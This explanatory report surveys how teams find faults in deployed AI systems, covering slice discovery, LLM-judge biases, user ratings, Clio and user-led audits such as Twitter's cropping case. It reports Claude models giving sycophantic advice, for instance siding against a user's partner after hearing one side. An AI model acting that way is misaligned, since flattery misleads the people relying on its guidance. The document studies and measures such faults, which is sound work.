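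A slice that looks convincing is no more likely to be described correctly. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs on display fit a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two algorithms. Students also disagreed about what the slices showed. Three students saw each slice, and all three agreed on only a quarter of them, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza.

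Johnson and colleagues could not check 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each. This gap matters because teams most need help with rare groups. The study also used students and ordinary objects, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better or worse.

The obvious remedy is to treat a discovered slice as a hypothesis and test it on a fuller set of cases. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool designed to collect every case that fits a description, including the ones the model got right.

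### Newer tests of slice discovery

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) found in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that language models pose a harder problem. They began with known faults. One of their datasets has 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with the skill it requires. They looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%.

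The researchers then tested whether four automated methods would describe the same weaknesses when given the models' answers without the skill labels. Results were mixed. The simplest method, which gave a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored highest in five of seven comparisons. More elaborate methods based on clustering generally did no better. These models are now old. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for the simplest method, and a current model might spot patterns it missed. But if better models make more scattered errors, as this small comparison weakly suggests, there may be fewer large patterns to find.

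In a user study, people who had learned a model's failure patterns were better at predicting when it would fail. But their accuracy when working with the model did not improve in the same way, perhaps because people who rightly distrust a model's algebra may not be able to do the algebra themselves.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that the phrases used to describe slices usually come from a second model, which has no information about why the first one failed. Their method works on models that first identify concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photograph of a mole, and then make a diagnosis from those concepts. It changes one concept at a time and checks whether the diagnosis changes, which can trace a group of errors to the concepts responsible. The method found well-known biases more reliably than earlier algorithms,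 but most models in use don't identify concepts first.

*FailureScope* (2026) grouped test questions mainly by which models failed on them, and found this more informative than the wording of the questions. But the 25 groups overlap heavily, scoring 0.119 on a measure of separation where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly distinct ones.

It is hard to say which approach is best because, as *HiBug2* (2025) notes, the field has no standard way to evaluate these algorithms, and people label the same data very differently. Many evaluations check whether an algorithm can rediscover a bias that researchers already knew about, which is a weak test of whether it will find one that nobody suspects. *HiBug2* does give an encouraging example of how finding a good slice can help. An image classifier had handled white, sitting teddy bears badly, and after the researchers trained it further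 on them, it improved on them and on overlapping groups too.

Any method that searches an existing test set can find a fault only if the set already contains examples of it, as *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges about its own algorithm. Clustering won't reveal that a chatbot fails in Welsh if none of the test questions are in Welsh. *GH-ESD* (2025) concludes that people will have to contribute ideas about what might go wrong. *ProbeLLM* (2026) instead uses existing tests as a starting point to generate new questions. It exposed many errors across five datasets, and it sorted the errors of weaker models into more groups. That could mean weaker models fail in more ways, or just that they make more errors, which then form more groups.

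### The biases of LLM judges

Stringham and colleagues used a language model to score how well each description matched a known weakness, and averaged three runs. Averaging removes some random variation, but it doesn't remove a bias that is present in every run. Any metric that depends on an LLM judge has the same problem.

Researchers have found several consistent biases in models used as judges. When a judge compares two answers, it may favour the one it reads first, or the one it reads last. It tends to score longer answers higher, even when the extra text adds nothing. It may also give higher marks to text from its own family of models, and a confident tone can offset a factual error in its scoring. The bias towards length is a particular problem for teams comparing versions, because an update that makes a chatbot wordier and slightly less accurate could well raise its scores.

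Teams can reduce some of these biases with little effort. They can counter order bias by showing the judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. They can also replace a general question about quality with specific ones, such as whether the answer states the correct deadline. In its version of a legal work test, Artificial Analysis has three judges grade each document on one criterion at a time, and gives no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication. Adding judges does little to reduce a bias they all share, as is also true of human labellers.

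To find out whether a judge is good enough, a team has people grade a sample of answers and compares the results. Suppose they grade 500 answers and find 50 faulty:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| People find it acceptable | 440 | 10 |
| People find it faulty | 30 | 20 |

The judge agrees with people on 460 of the 500 answers, or 92%, but because faults are rare, Cohen's kappa is only about 0.46. The most useful number is the share of faults the judge caught, which was 20 of 50, or 40%. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 54%.

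A judge this weak makes regressions look smaller than they are. It fails 6% of the answers in the sample. If an update raised the true share of faulty answers from 10% to 20%, and the judge still caught 40% of them, it would fail about 9.8% of answers, so a ten-point regression would look like less than four points. The team could correct for this, since it knows how often the judge misses faults and raises false alarms.

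The human grades may be wrong. An AI engineer at a business-intelligence company told Wang and colleagues that two people often share blind spots when they label data. The company now has a model suggest each label, and one expert settles any disagreement. The engineer reported that models trained on these labels were 5% more accurate than those trained on two people's labels. This is one person's account, but it suggests that when a judge and a human grader disagree, the team should check the answer before assuming the judge is wrong.

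A more basic problem is that the comparison covers only the kinds of faults in the sample. Suppose the update doubles the share of faulty answers to 20%, but the new faults are of a kind the judge never catches, such as references to a policy that the company has withdrawn. The judge would then fail about 5.8% of answers, slightly fewer than before. The team's corrected figure would also show a slight improvement, because the correction assumes that the judge still catches 40% of faults. To notice the decline, the team would need people to grade a fresh sample from each new version, including answers that the judge had passed.

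## What can a team learn from ratings and complaints?

Users ask questions that no test set contains, so a single detailed complaint can reveal a fault that a team's metrics and LLM judge both missed. Ratings are much less useful for judging how well a system works overall, because few users leave them and those who do are not typical.

### The channels

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user chooses to give. Report forms and support tickets let people describe what went wrong, but they take effort, and the support agent who reads a ticket may never talk to the people who build the model. A complaint on social media can reach a company that has no report form, but it often comes as a screenshot without the earlier part of the conversation. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons take one click and apply to a particular answer, but the team can't tell from a thumbs-down alone why the user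 disliked the answer.

Users rarely rate answers. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an in-house coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues describe an Amazon chatbot whose users rated 212 of 6,616 answers in one month, or about 3%. Of those ratings, 181 were thumbs-down.

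Implicit feedback is a sign of satisfaction or trouble in what users do. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) proposed looking for it in the conversation, for example when a user writes "that's wrong" or rephrases a question. *TRACE* (2026), a method for improving AI agents, adds frustrated language and a sudden change of topic, which may mean that the user gave up. It gives each sign a weight and sends a conversation for investigation if the strongest sign passes a threshold. Weak signs therefore never trigger an investigation, however many there are.

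Implicit feedback is more plentiful than ratings. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each message that followed an answer. It found a positive or negative mood in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as the developers had rated. People who checked a sample of the messages labelled negative agreed with 85% of the labels. The researchers first had to separate out pasted error messages, which the model often mistook for complaints.

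Many dissatisfied users give little sign of it. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The researchers tested whether detectors could identify those answers from the user's next message. On a score where random guessing gets 17.8 and a perfect detector gets 100, the best detectors averaged about 33. One dissatisfied user, who had asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop, just wrote "SHORTER". Other users changed the subject because they were ready to move on, and some detectors mistook this for dissatisfaction.

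People find the task hard too, at least in general conversation. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a study by OpenAI, reports a kappa of only 0.13 for agreement between people who judged the quality of ChatGPT conversations. Two of the Google researchers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 when they labelled developers' messages.

### From one complaint to a confirmed fault

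Suppose a user asks a coding assistant how to clear inactive accounts out of a database. The assistant replies with "DELETE FROM users", which deletes every account because it lacks the condition limiting it to inactive ones. The user clicks thumbs-down and writes that all the accounts are gone. The complaint is invented, but *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives this error as an example of a fault to plant in good answers.

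Someone on the team first retrieves the whole conversation, along with the model version, its background instructions and any documents it had read. They then run the command on a dummy database to check whether the user is right, because, as Nam and colleagues point out, a correct answer can frustrate a user who doesn't understand it.

The team also has to decide whether the complaint is about a fault, as the deleted accounts clearly were, or a preference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should have been vegan. They had a language model sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as containing something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

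Next the team tries to reproduce the fault. Because the answers vary, it sends the same conversation to the same version many times, say 20. If three of the 20 answers omit the condition, the team has reproduced the fault. The team can't dismiss the complaint even if all 20 are correct, because a fault that occurs in 5% of answers has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 attempts. With 100 attempts, that chance falls below 1%.

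Finally, the team checks how far the fault extends by asking the assistant, in different wordings, to delete old orders or cancelled bookings. If the assistant often leaves out the condition there too, the team has confirmed a general fault that could destroy other customers' data. It can then add these requests to its test set to catch the same problem in later versions.

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic researchers took conversations, submitted by users through the feedback buttons, in which older Claude models had been sycophantic. They gave newer models the first part of each conversation, presenting the older models' replies as the newer models' own, and checked whether the sycophancy continued. This test is deliberately hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Its results can show whether a new model resists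 an old fault better, but not how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

### Why the average rating misleads

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a week and 90% of them are satisfactory. Satisfied users rarely rate the chatbot, while dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to.

| | Conversations | Share rated | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 9,000 | 1% | 90 thumbs-up |
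| Unsatisfactory | 1,000 | 10% | 100 thumbs-down |

Only 90 of the 190 ratings are positive, so the apparent satisfaction rate is 47%. Collecting the same kind of ratings from ten times as many conversations would make this estimate more precise but would not remove its bias.

Even if the bias in ratings is constant, a team that watches only for changes can miss a new fault. Suppose a fault spoils 90 more conversations in a week, and one in ten of those users clicks thumbs-down. That adds nine to the usual 100. The weekly count already varies by about ten through chance, so 109 looks like an ordinary week.

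The fault is much easier to see if all 90 conversations are about one topic, such as cancelling a subscription, that comes up in 200 conversations a week. Normally, 20 of those users are dissatisfied and about two give a thumbs-down. With the fault, 110 are dissatisfied and about 11 give a thumbs-down. A jump that large would happen by chance about once in 120,000 weeks, so a false alarm this big should be extremely rare even if the team watches 50 topics of this size. But if the 90 conversations were spread evenly over the 50 topics, each topic would gain only about 0.2 thumbs-down, and none would stand out.

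Ratings can even mislead a team about whether satisfaction is rising or falling. Amazon updated its chatbot between February and March. The rated answers alone suggested that satisfaction had risen significantly. Zhao and colleagues then trained a model to predict ratings from automatic scores of each answer, such as whether it stuck to its sources, and applied it to a larger sample that included unrated answers. By this estimate, satisfaction had fallen significantly. The second result is more believable because it draws on 3,302 answers instead of 134 and because several of the automatic scores had also fallen. Still, the model was trained on ratings from the same unrepresentative users, so it probably keeps some of their bias.

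The team also used the automatic scores to decide what to work on first. Answers had become less faithful to their sources, so the team worked on faithfulness and on how the chatbot finds its sources. It then had the new version answer the old questions, and the model predicted a small improvement. This prediction was made before release and still had to be confirmed with real users.

### Correcting for who responds

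The ratings don't contain enough information for a team to correct them with statistics. The same 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down could come from a chatbot that satisfies only half its users, if 1.8% of 5,000 satisfied users clicked thumbs-up and 2% of 5,000 dissatisfied users clicked thumbs-down. The team can't use two counts to work out three unknowns: the share of good conversations, how often satisfied users click, and how often dissatisfied users click.

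*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) supplies the missing information as a prior, a rough expectation that goes into the calculation before the data. The prior is that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so. The paper assumes nothing in particular about how good the answers are. Its method groups conversations by topic and estimates how good the answers are in each topic, using information from the other topics to help estimate those with few ratings. It then averages these estimates, weighting each topic by its number of conversations, whereas a raw average gives more weight to topics that attract more ratings.

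The method was tested on UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers scored by GPT-4. Those scores were treated as the truth, which made 62.5% of the answers satisfactory, and simulated users rated some of the answers. In the main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The raw average was 26%, 36 points too low. With prior information, the method estimated 55%, about 8 points too low. Four versions without it missed by 22 to 33 points, one of them far too high.

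Morandi and Viswanathan then varied how likely dissatisfied users were to respond compared with satisfied users, from equally likely to 30 times as likely. The corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 points, while the raw average was off by up to 43 points. The raw average was more accurate only when both groups were equally likely to respond.

The result shows that prior information can correct the estimate, but the simulation made the task easier than it would be in practice. The simulated response rates for satisfied users ranged from 2% to 12% and averaged 7%, exactly the centre of the prior. About 17% of the simulated answers got ratings, compared with 0.6% at Google and 3% at Amazon. The researchers also dropped the answers that didn't fit any topic, which were nearly half of the total, and a real team might find its rarest faults among those.

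For real products, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a team assume about half of the answers are good and use the counts on its own dashboard to set the prior. In the example above, this would imply that 1.8% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are 1.1 times as likely to respond. The real figures are 1% and ten times. The correction would therefore start by assuming that the chatbot satisfies about half its users, and the team could not tell from the ratings that this was wrong.

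Even when the method worked, its 95% range in the main test ran from 38% to 72%. That range accurately reflects how little the ratings show, but it's far too wide to detect a bad update. A team that wants to know its overall quality would do better to pick 400 conversations at random and have people grade them. If 90% are satisfactory, the margin of error is about three points either way. Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend a small graded sample as a check.

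### Whether feedback helps to fix faults

Researchers also disagree about how useful complaints are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users were unhappy with, once using the user's complaint and once starting again from the original question. An automatic scorer scored the complaint-based rewrite higher in only 48% of comparisons, and in 19% when the scorer wasn't given the complaint.

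They then trained two small models on such rewrites. Using complaints usually helped on a test of short questions, but on a test of longer, harder ones, the models did worse than those trained on rewrites made without complaints. Positive feedback was also a problem, because some users praised a model for breaking its rules. Liu and colleagues concluded that feedback is useful for learning about users but noisy as training data.

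Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected the scoring was at fault. They took strong answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had a model plant a small error in each answer in four different ways, which produced 2,000 faulty answers. The same model wrote a complaint that a user might make about each error. That model and a smaller one then each tried to improve the answers, with and without the complaint. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

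| Faults fixed | Without the complaint | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Vague complaints also helped, but less. In a smaller test, when a message said only that the answer was wrong, the share of planted errors that were fixed rose by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller.

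The researchers took the cases where only the answer written with the complaint fixed the fault, and asked an LLM judge which answer was better. With real complaints, the judge chose the fixed answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. With planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%. The judge seemed to favor answers with better style. It did worst on faults that a model of similar ability couldn't fix without help, probably because it couldn't detect them.

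The evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real complaints. For real complaints, an answer counted as "fixed" if it did what the user had asked for, which favors a model that was given the request. When a person checked a sample of these verdicts, agreement (kappa) was only 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors. But the complaints about planted errors were unusually good, because their author knew exactly what was wrong, which real users often don't.

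The two studies are compatible, because a complaint can help a team locate and repair a particular fault even if thousands of complaints together are poor training material. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to carry over to training but did not test this. For a team trying to find faults, locating and repairing them matters more than training. The practical lesson is to check a repair against the fault itself. An LLM judge asked which of two database answers was better might well choose the one with the nicer explanation, whereas a simple program could check whether the condition is there.

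### Grouping conversations automatically

A team can notice that 11 thumbs-down came from one topic only if it knows what each conversation was about, and a popular chatbot has too many conversations for people to read. In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool that uses Claude to sort them (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Claude extracts a few facts about each conversation, such as its subject and language, and leaves out private details. Clio groups similar descriptions, much as slice-discovery algorithms group similar cases. Claude then gives each group a title and a summary, and arranges thousands of groups under broader headings for an analyst to browse.

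On almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio matched 94% to the right category, where guessing would have matched 5%. Sorting 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

An analyst can find a problem this way without anticipating it. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account of the tool, reports, for example, that the company's safety filters sometimes missed harmful material when a user asked Claude to translate it. The filters also wrongly flagged people who wanted advice on their own CVs and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

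Grouping conversations by subject shows what people ask about, but not whether the answers were good. To judge that, an analyst also needs something like a rating or an LLM judge's verdict for each conversation. Analysts can also miss rare faults, because Clio discards small groups to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers might extract private information from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. An analyst might never see a fault that affected 30 speakers of one language.

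Anthropic's study of personal guidance shows how a breakdown by topic can reveal where a problem is more common. Researchers started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model used as an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some conversations, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

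Anthropic chose to work on relationships first. Spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy, but relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones. The breakdown also showed that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. The company built training examples around this pattern, and the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, had half its predecessor's rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance. Anthropic acknowledges that other changes to the model may have contributed.

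Thumbs-down ratings would probably have been a bad way to find this fault, because people who are told they are right have little reason to complain. Sycophantic answers may even get more thumbs-up, which is a problem for companies that use ratings to train their models. The grader did not depend on whether users were pleased, but people checked only a small part of its work, using conversations that users had agreed to share, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large sample suggests.

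### People whom feedback does not reach

Some dissatisfied users leave without complaining. In the Google study, about a third of the conversations contained only one message from the developer, so there was no reaction to read. Presumably some of those developers had got what they needed and others had given up. Nam and colleagues also found that developers who stopped using the assistant tended to write more negative messages before they left, though the link was weak.

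Ratings can improve because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose half of the 1,000 dissatisfied users in the earlier example never come back. The following week there are still 90 thumbs-up but only 50 thumbs-down, so apparent satisfaction rises from 47% to 64% even though the system hasn't improved. A team can guard against this by tracking how many users return and contacting some of those who don't.

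Other people don't know that anything went wrong, or find out too late. A user may be happy with an answer that is subtly incorrect, and someone who gets the wrong voter registration deadline may not learn of the mistake until election day. In a survey of 500 Americans who use language models by the research centre Imagining the Digital Future (2025), 23% believed they had made a significant mistake or a bad decision by relying on information from one. That figure leaves out anyone who hasn't noticed their mistake. Since a conversation log ends before the user acts on the advice, Anthropic suggests interviewing people afterwards.

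The largest gap concerns people affected by a system they never use. When Claude tells someone that their partner is to blame, the partner can't click thumbs-down. When a lender's model refuses an applicant, the user is the loan officer, who may be satisfied with the model. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers and everyone who connects to Claude through its developer interface from their published results. Those groups would include most companies that use Claude to make decisions about other people.

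Lenders and employers can reach some of these people by telling them that a model was involved and giving them a way to appeal. *Constraining Participation* (2024) argues that AI companies should also discuss the purpose of their systems with the groups those systems affect, instead of only collecting users' preferences about answers. But people will appeal only if they suspect a fault, and the Black patients whom the hospital algorithm ranked too low probably didn't know it existed.

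## What do users find when they are asked to audit a system?

Users can find faults that a company's tests missed, especially faults that mainly affect people unlike those who built the system. They are worse at working out how common a fault is or what causes it. In a user-engaged audit, a team asks users to search for harmful or faulty behaviour instead of waiting for their complaints. The idea comes from cases where users did this unprompted.

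### Audits that users started themselves

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collected 15 cases of everyday auditing. An everyday audit usually begins when someone notices odd behaviour during normal use and tells others. They suggest explanations and test them, and in the best case the company fixes the fault.

On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site turned this into an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. The site gave them no way to talk to one another, so they tried different combinations of marks separately and described the problem in their reviews. Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1.

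Business owners suspected that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's forums, and some reviewers posted new reviews to see whether they would appear. The dispute led to many lawsuits, which failed for lack of scientific evidence. It still got far more publicity than the Booking.com case, where the users had proof. Shen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the owners' livelihoods were at stake, or because they could organise. The amount of attention an everyday audit gets is therefore a poor guide to whether the users are right.

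### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter, now called X, used to crop photographs automatically to fit its timeline. A model trained on records of where people look in pictures scored each part of a photograph, and the crop centred on the point with the highest score. In September 2020 a user posted a screenshot of a video call between himself and a Black colleague. The preview showed only him, even after he swapped the two sides.

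Thousands of people joined the discussion, and many ran their own tests. One put the politicians Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When somebody suggested that the model was selecting McConnell because of his red tie, a tester swapped the men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and a few used pictures of dogs instead.

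These were sensible tests, but people are more likely to share an example that shows bias than one that doesn't. One user therefore ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photographs. The photographs had plain white backgrounds, and the model favoured Black people.

Twitter first responded, in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, that its analyses had not shown racial or gender bias. It had compared each pair of groups 200 times, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A preference of 54% to 46% would therefore usually have looked like chance.

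Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) then ran a much larger test for the company, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. For each pair of groups, they joined two celebrity photographs 10,000 times, which cut the margin of error to one percentage point. The model favoured women over men and, less strongly, white people over Black people. It chose white women over Black men 63.5% of the time. A preference that large should have shown up in 200 comparisons, so the tests probably differed in something besides size, perhaps the photographs.

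The users were right that the model favoured white people, at least on photographs like these. But even when a white woman was paired with a Black man, the model chose the man more than a third of the time, which would have been hard to guess from the examples that spread online.

The cause is less certain. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining them, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, so the model may have scored lighter skin higher because it contrasted more with them. This would also explain why the user's test on white backgrounds gave the opposite result.

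The cropping method made small differences in score matter more. Suppose two faces in a photograph score 0.51 and 0.49. The model will show the first face every time, so if 1,000 people share the photograph, all 1,000 previews will leave out the second person.

Users also suspected that the model cropped pictures to focus on women's bodies. In 2019 the preview for a news article had cut off the heads of two women but not those of two men. Yee and colleagues examined 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, chosen because they were likely to show the whole body. At most three crops in each group missed the head, and these centred on things like the numbers on sports shirts. The users had seen a real fault, but their explanation for it was probably wrong. However, the sample was small, and three misses in 100 is compatible with a true rate of 8%, which would affect a great many pictures on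 a site of Twitter's size.

Yee and colleagues recommended dropping this kind of cropping even though many of the measured gaps were modest. They argued that no fairness metric could capture one of the users' main complaints, that people had no say in how their own pictures appeared. In May 2021 Twitter began showing ordinary photographs uncropped on phones.

### The bias bounty

In the summer of 2021, Twitter gave outsiders one of its models and the model's code and invited them to look for harms the company had missed (*Algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, 2021). The contest was open for just over a week.

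Twitter's own study had reported only on race and gender, but entrants to its bias bounty challenge examined a much wider range of biases, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. The winner altered photographs of faces and found that the model preferred slimmer and younger ones, as well as lighter skin and feminine features. The second-placed entry showed that the model rarely chose people with white hair, and also examined group photographs that included people with disabilities. Another entry found that the model favoured English over Arabic script in memes, and a fourth found that it favoured emojis with lighter skin. Several entrants independently reported similar harms, which makes those findings more believable.

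The judges needed a way to score very different entries without discouraging unusual ones. The number of points depended on the type of harm, and entrants earned credit for explaining why a harm mattered as well as for their code.

The bounty is better evidence for opening a system to many outsiders than for asking ordinary users to audit it. Twitter aimed it at "ethical AI hackers", and entrants had to design their own assessment of the model. Some successful entrants, however, had no expertise in machine learning. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* objected that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures. The five winners shared only $7,000. Twitter was also already phasing out the cropping, so it risked little by inviting criticism.

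### Running a user-engaged audit inside a company

Other companies have tried less public user audits. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023), 12 practitioners at nine companies described attempts that used small user studies, focus groups, paid online workers and reporting tools built into products.

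Practitioners asked users mainly because their teams had blind spots. Nobody on one translation team spoke the language it was working on. Another team had invented fictional users to represent Black artists, then realised the characters only reflected what a group of white people imagined. Practitioners also wanted to know why an output offended someone, which they couldn't learn from a fairness metric. Five wanted quotations from users to help persuade colleagues that a problem was worth fixing.

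All 12 had trouble recruiting the right people. Six relied on personal contacts or existing customers, which tends to reproduce the gaps they were trying to fill. A US company with few Asian employees struggled to find Japanese and Korean users to judge its labels for the sea between their countries, whose name is disputed. Another team tried to decide which combinations of identities it needed, but the possibilities "blew up into a billion different categories".

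A team has to decide how much to tell the users it recruits. Users who got too little guidance misunderstood the task or left out details the team needed. But a question such as "is this output biased against women?" directs everyone towards a fault the team has already thought of. One team got more probing criticism after it explained the reasons for its design, because users could then question those reasons as well as the outputs.

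All 12 practitioners paid their users, but setting fair pay for exploring a system is hard. Paying per report penalises someone who spends an hour on careful tests and finds nothing. Hourly pay rewards people who only pretend to look. One team considered paying for "quality" feedback but couldn't define quality, so it dropped the idea. Another team used stars and a leaderboard.

Companies also hesitated because of publicity. Six practitioners worried about it, and one had seen users look for the worst output they could produce and post it on social media instead of reporting it. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a partial solution from security researchers, in which the person who finds a fault keeps it private for an agreed period and may go public if the company hasn't fixed it by then. This protects the company from surprise disclosures and gives users some leverage.

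Privacy and legal rules made it hard for all 12 practitioners to learn users' backgrounds, which they needed to know to choose auditors and interpret their reports. Some also feared that users would upload other people's photographs, or that competitors would learn too much about an unreleased model.

Even a good report may not lead to action. Eight practitioners said that their companies prioritise some users' reports over others', and one said that priority depended on "yelling power". Data scientists told another practitioner that a study of a marginalised group needed large-scale evidence first, but there was none because the company had never counted those people as users. These practitioners were enthusiasts, mostly at large companies and all in the United States, so the typical company probably has at least as much trouble.

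### The trouble with majority votes

Audit reports often conflict, and settling the disagreement by majority vote can overrule the people a system harms. Suppose ten people rate an image, and only the two who belong to the group it demeans flag it. The image passes by eight votes to two. Adding raters doesn't help if the mix stays the same, because 1,000 people would pass it by 800 to 200. Smaller groups may have no vote at all. If a group makes up 5% of the population and a team picks ten raters at random, there is a 60% chance that none of them belongs to the group.

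One practitioner told Deng and colleagues that in ordinary data labelling, a team would throw out a rater who always contradicts everyone else, but in an audit that person may be the only one who noticed the problem.

If ten raters each wrongly flag 5% of harmless images, about 40% of those images will get at least one flag. A team that accepts every flag will then spend most of its time on false alarms.

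Counting the votes separately for each group, as in a disaggregated evaluation, works better. Here both members of the demeaned group flagged the image and none of the other eight raters did. If raters make mistakes independently, two particular people will both flag a harmless image about once in 400 cases (0.05 × 0.05), so the team has good reason to show this image to more people from that group.

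This works best when the team decides beforehand which groups to compare. For about 9% of harmless images, at least two of the ten raters will flag the image by mistake, and a team that searches hard enough afterwards can usually find something those raters have in common. The team also has to know which group each rater belongs to, but privacy rules often prevent it from getting that information.

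### WeAudit

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a website to deal with several of these difficulties. They first watched 11 people test an image generator and interviewed seven practitioners. Most of the users didn't draw on their own lives until someone suggested it, and all of them struggled to explain what was wrong with an image that bothered them. The website takes people through six steps:

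1. Explore. The user types a description and gets a set of images. They can look at examples from earlier expert audits for ideas, and see which topics other users have neglected.
2. Inspect. They compare the images from two descriptions side by side, such as "professor" and "teaching assistant".
3. Reflect. They consider whether the difference could harm them or people they know.
4. Report. A form asks what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if someone fixed the problem.
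5. Discuss. Other users comment on the report in a forum.
6. Verify. Other people check whether the report is clear and whether they can understand why its author considers the output harmful.

The researchers tried this with 45 students at a US university. The students audited the image generator Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes and could use the forum for the next three weeks. They wrote 164 reports, and 17 students posted comments. The researchers then paid 84 online workers to verify the reports and showed the results to ten practitioners.

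The comparison feature seems to have been the most useful, since 74% of the reports involved more than one description. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the pictures of "Indian people", which were noticeably better. A team that rated images one at a time could easily have missed this.

The students did not search as widely as the researchers had hoped. Of the 205 labels they used for affected groups, 37% were for race and 32% for gender, which experts also usually test. Students who read more of the expert examples filed reports at a higher rate, but many of those reports were small variations on the examples. Pointing out neglected topics, such as disability, prompted some students to try them, but the gap in coverage remained large.

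Practitioners particularly valued the explanations of why an output was harmful and to whom. They also liked a tick-box that let students say whether the harm they reported affected them personally. One practitioner said that it would help the team give more weight to reports from those affected without collecting sensitive details, so it could also help with the majority-vote problem. Some practitioners would use other students' expressions of surprise to decide what to fix first, because a surprising fault is likely to attract public attention. Deng and colleagues point out that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people harmed.

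The practitioners wanted people filing reports to rate how severe each harm was, and wanted tools for making sense of many reports at once. Dozens of the 164 reports were hard to interpret, partly because the students had no particular use for the images in mind. Each report took about five sets of descriptions on average, and some students who filed few reports wrote especially useful ones, so paying by the report would have been unfair to them.

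On average, about 80% of the verifiers could understand why a report's author saw harm. In a few cases, most verifiers could not understand why, although every member of the research team could. The researchers suspect that the people who wrote these reports came from groups with few members among the verifiers. A majority vote is likely to fail in such cases.

The study had no comparison group using an ordinary interface, so it can't show how many more faults WeAudit helped people find. The practitioners were also judging reports about a product that wasn't theirs, and it is easier to call a report useful when you don't have to act on it.

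### Teenagers as auditors

Adults may miss faults that are obvious to younger users. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (Solyst, Peng and colleagues, 2025), 17 people aged 13 to 17 tried to "break" an image generator, an image search engine and a search bar that suggests how to finish a query. They then had a 15-minute lesson on fairness in AI and tried again.

The teenagers decided what to test based on their own identities and their knowledge of hobbies and fast-moving trends. An adult might not know a new trend well enough to notice that a system had got it wrong. After the lesson, the teenagers had better-developed ideas about what to look for, though some of that improvement could have come from practice, since they had all tried the same three systems once already. Most participants were girls, and 14 of the 17 reported some experience with computing or AI, so other teenagers might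 find different things or need more help.

### AI help for user auditors

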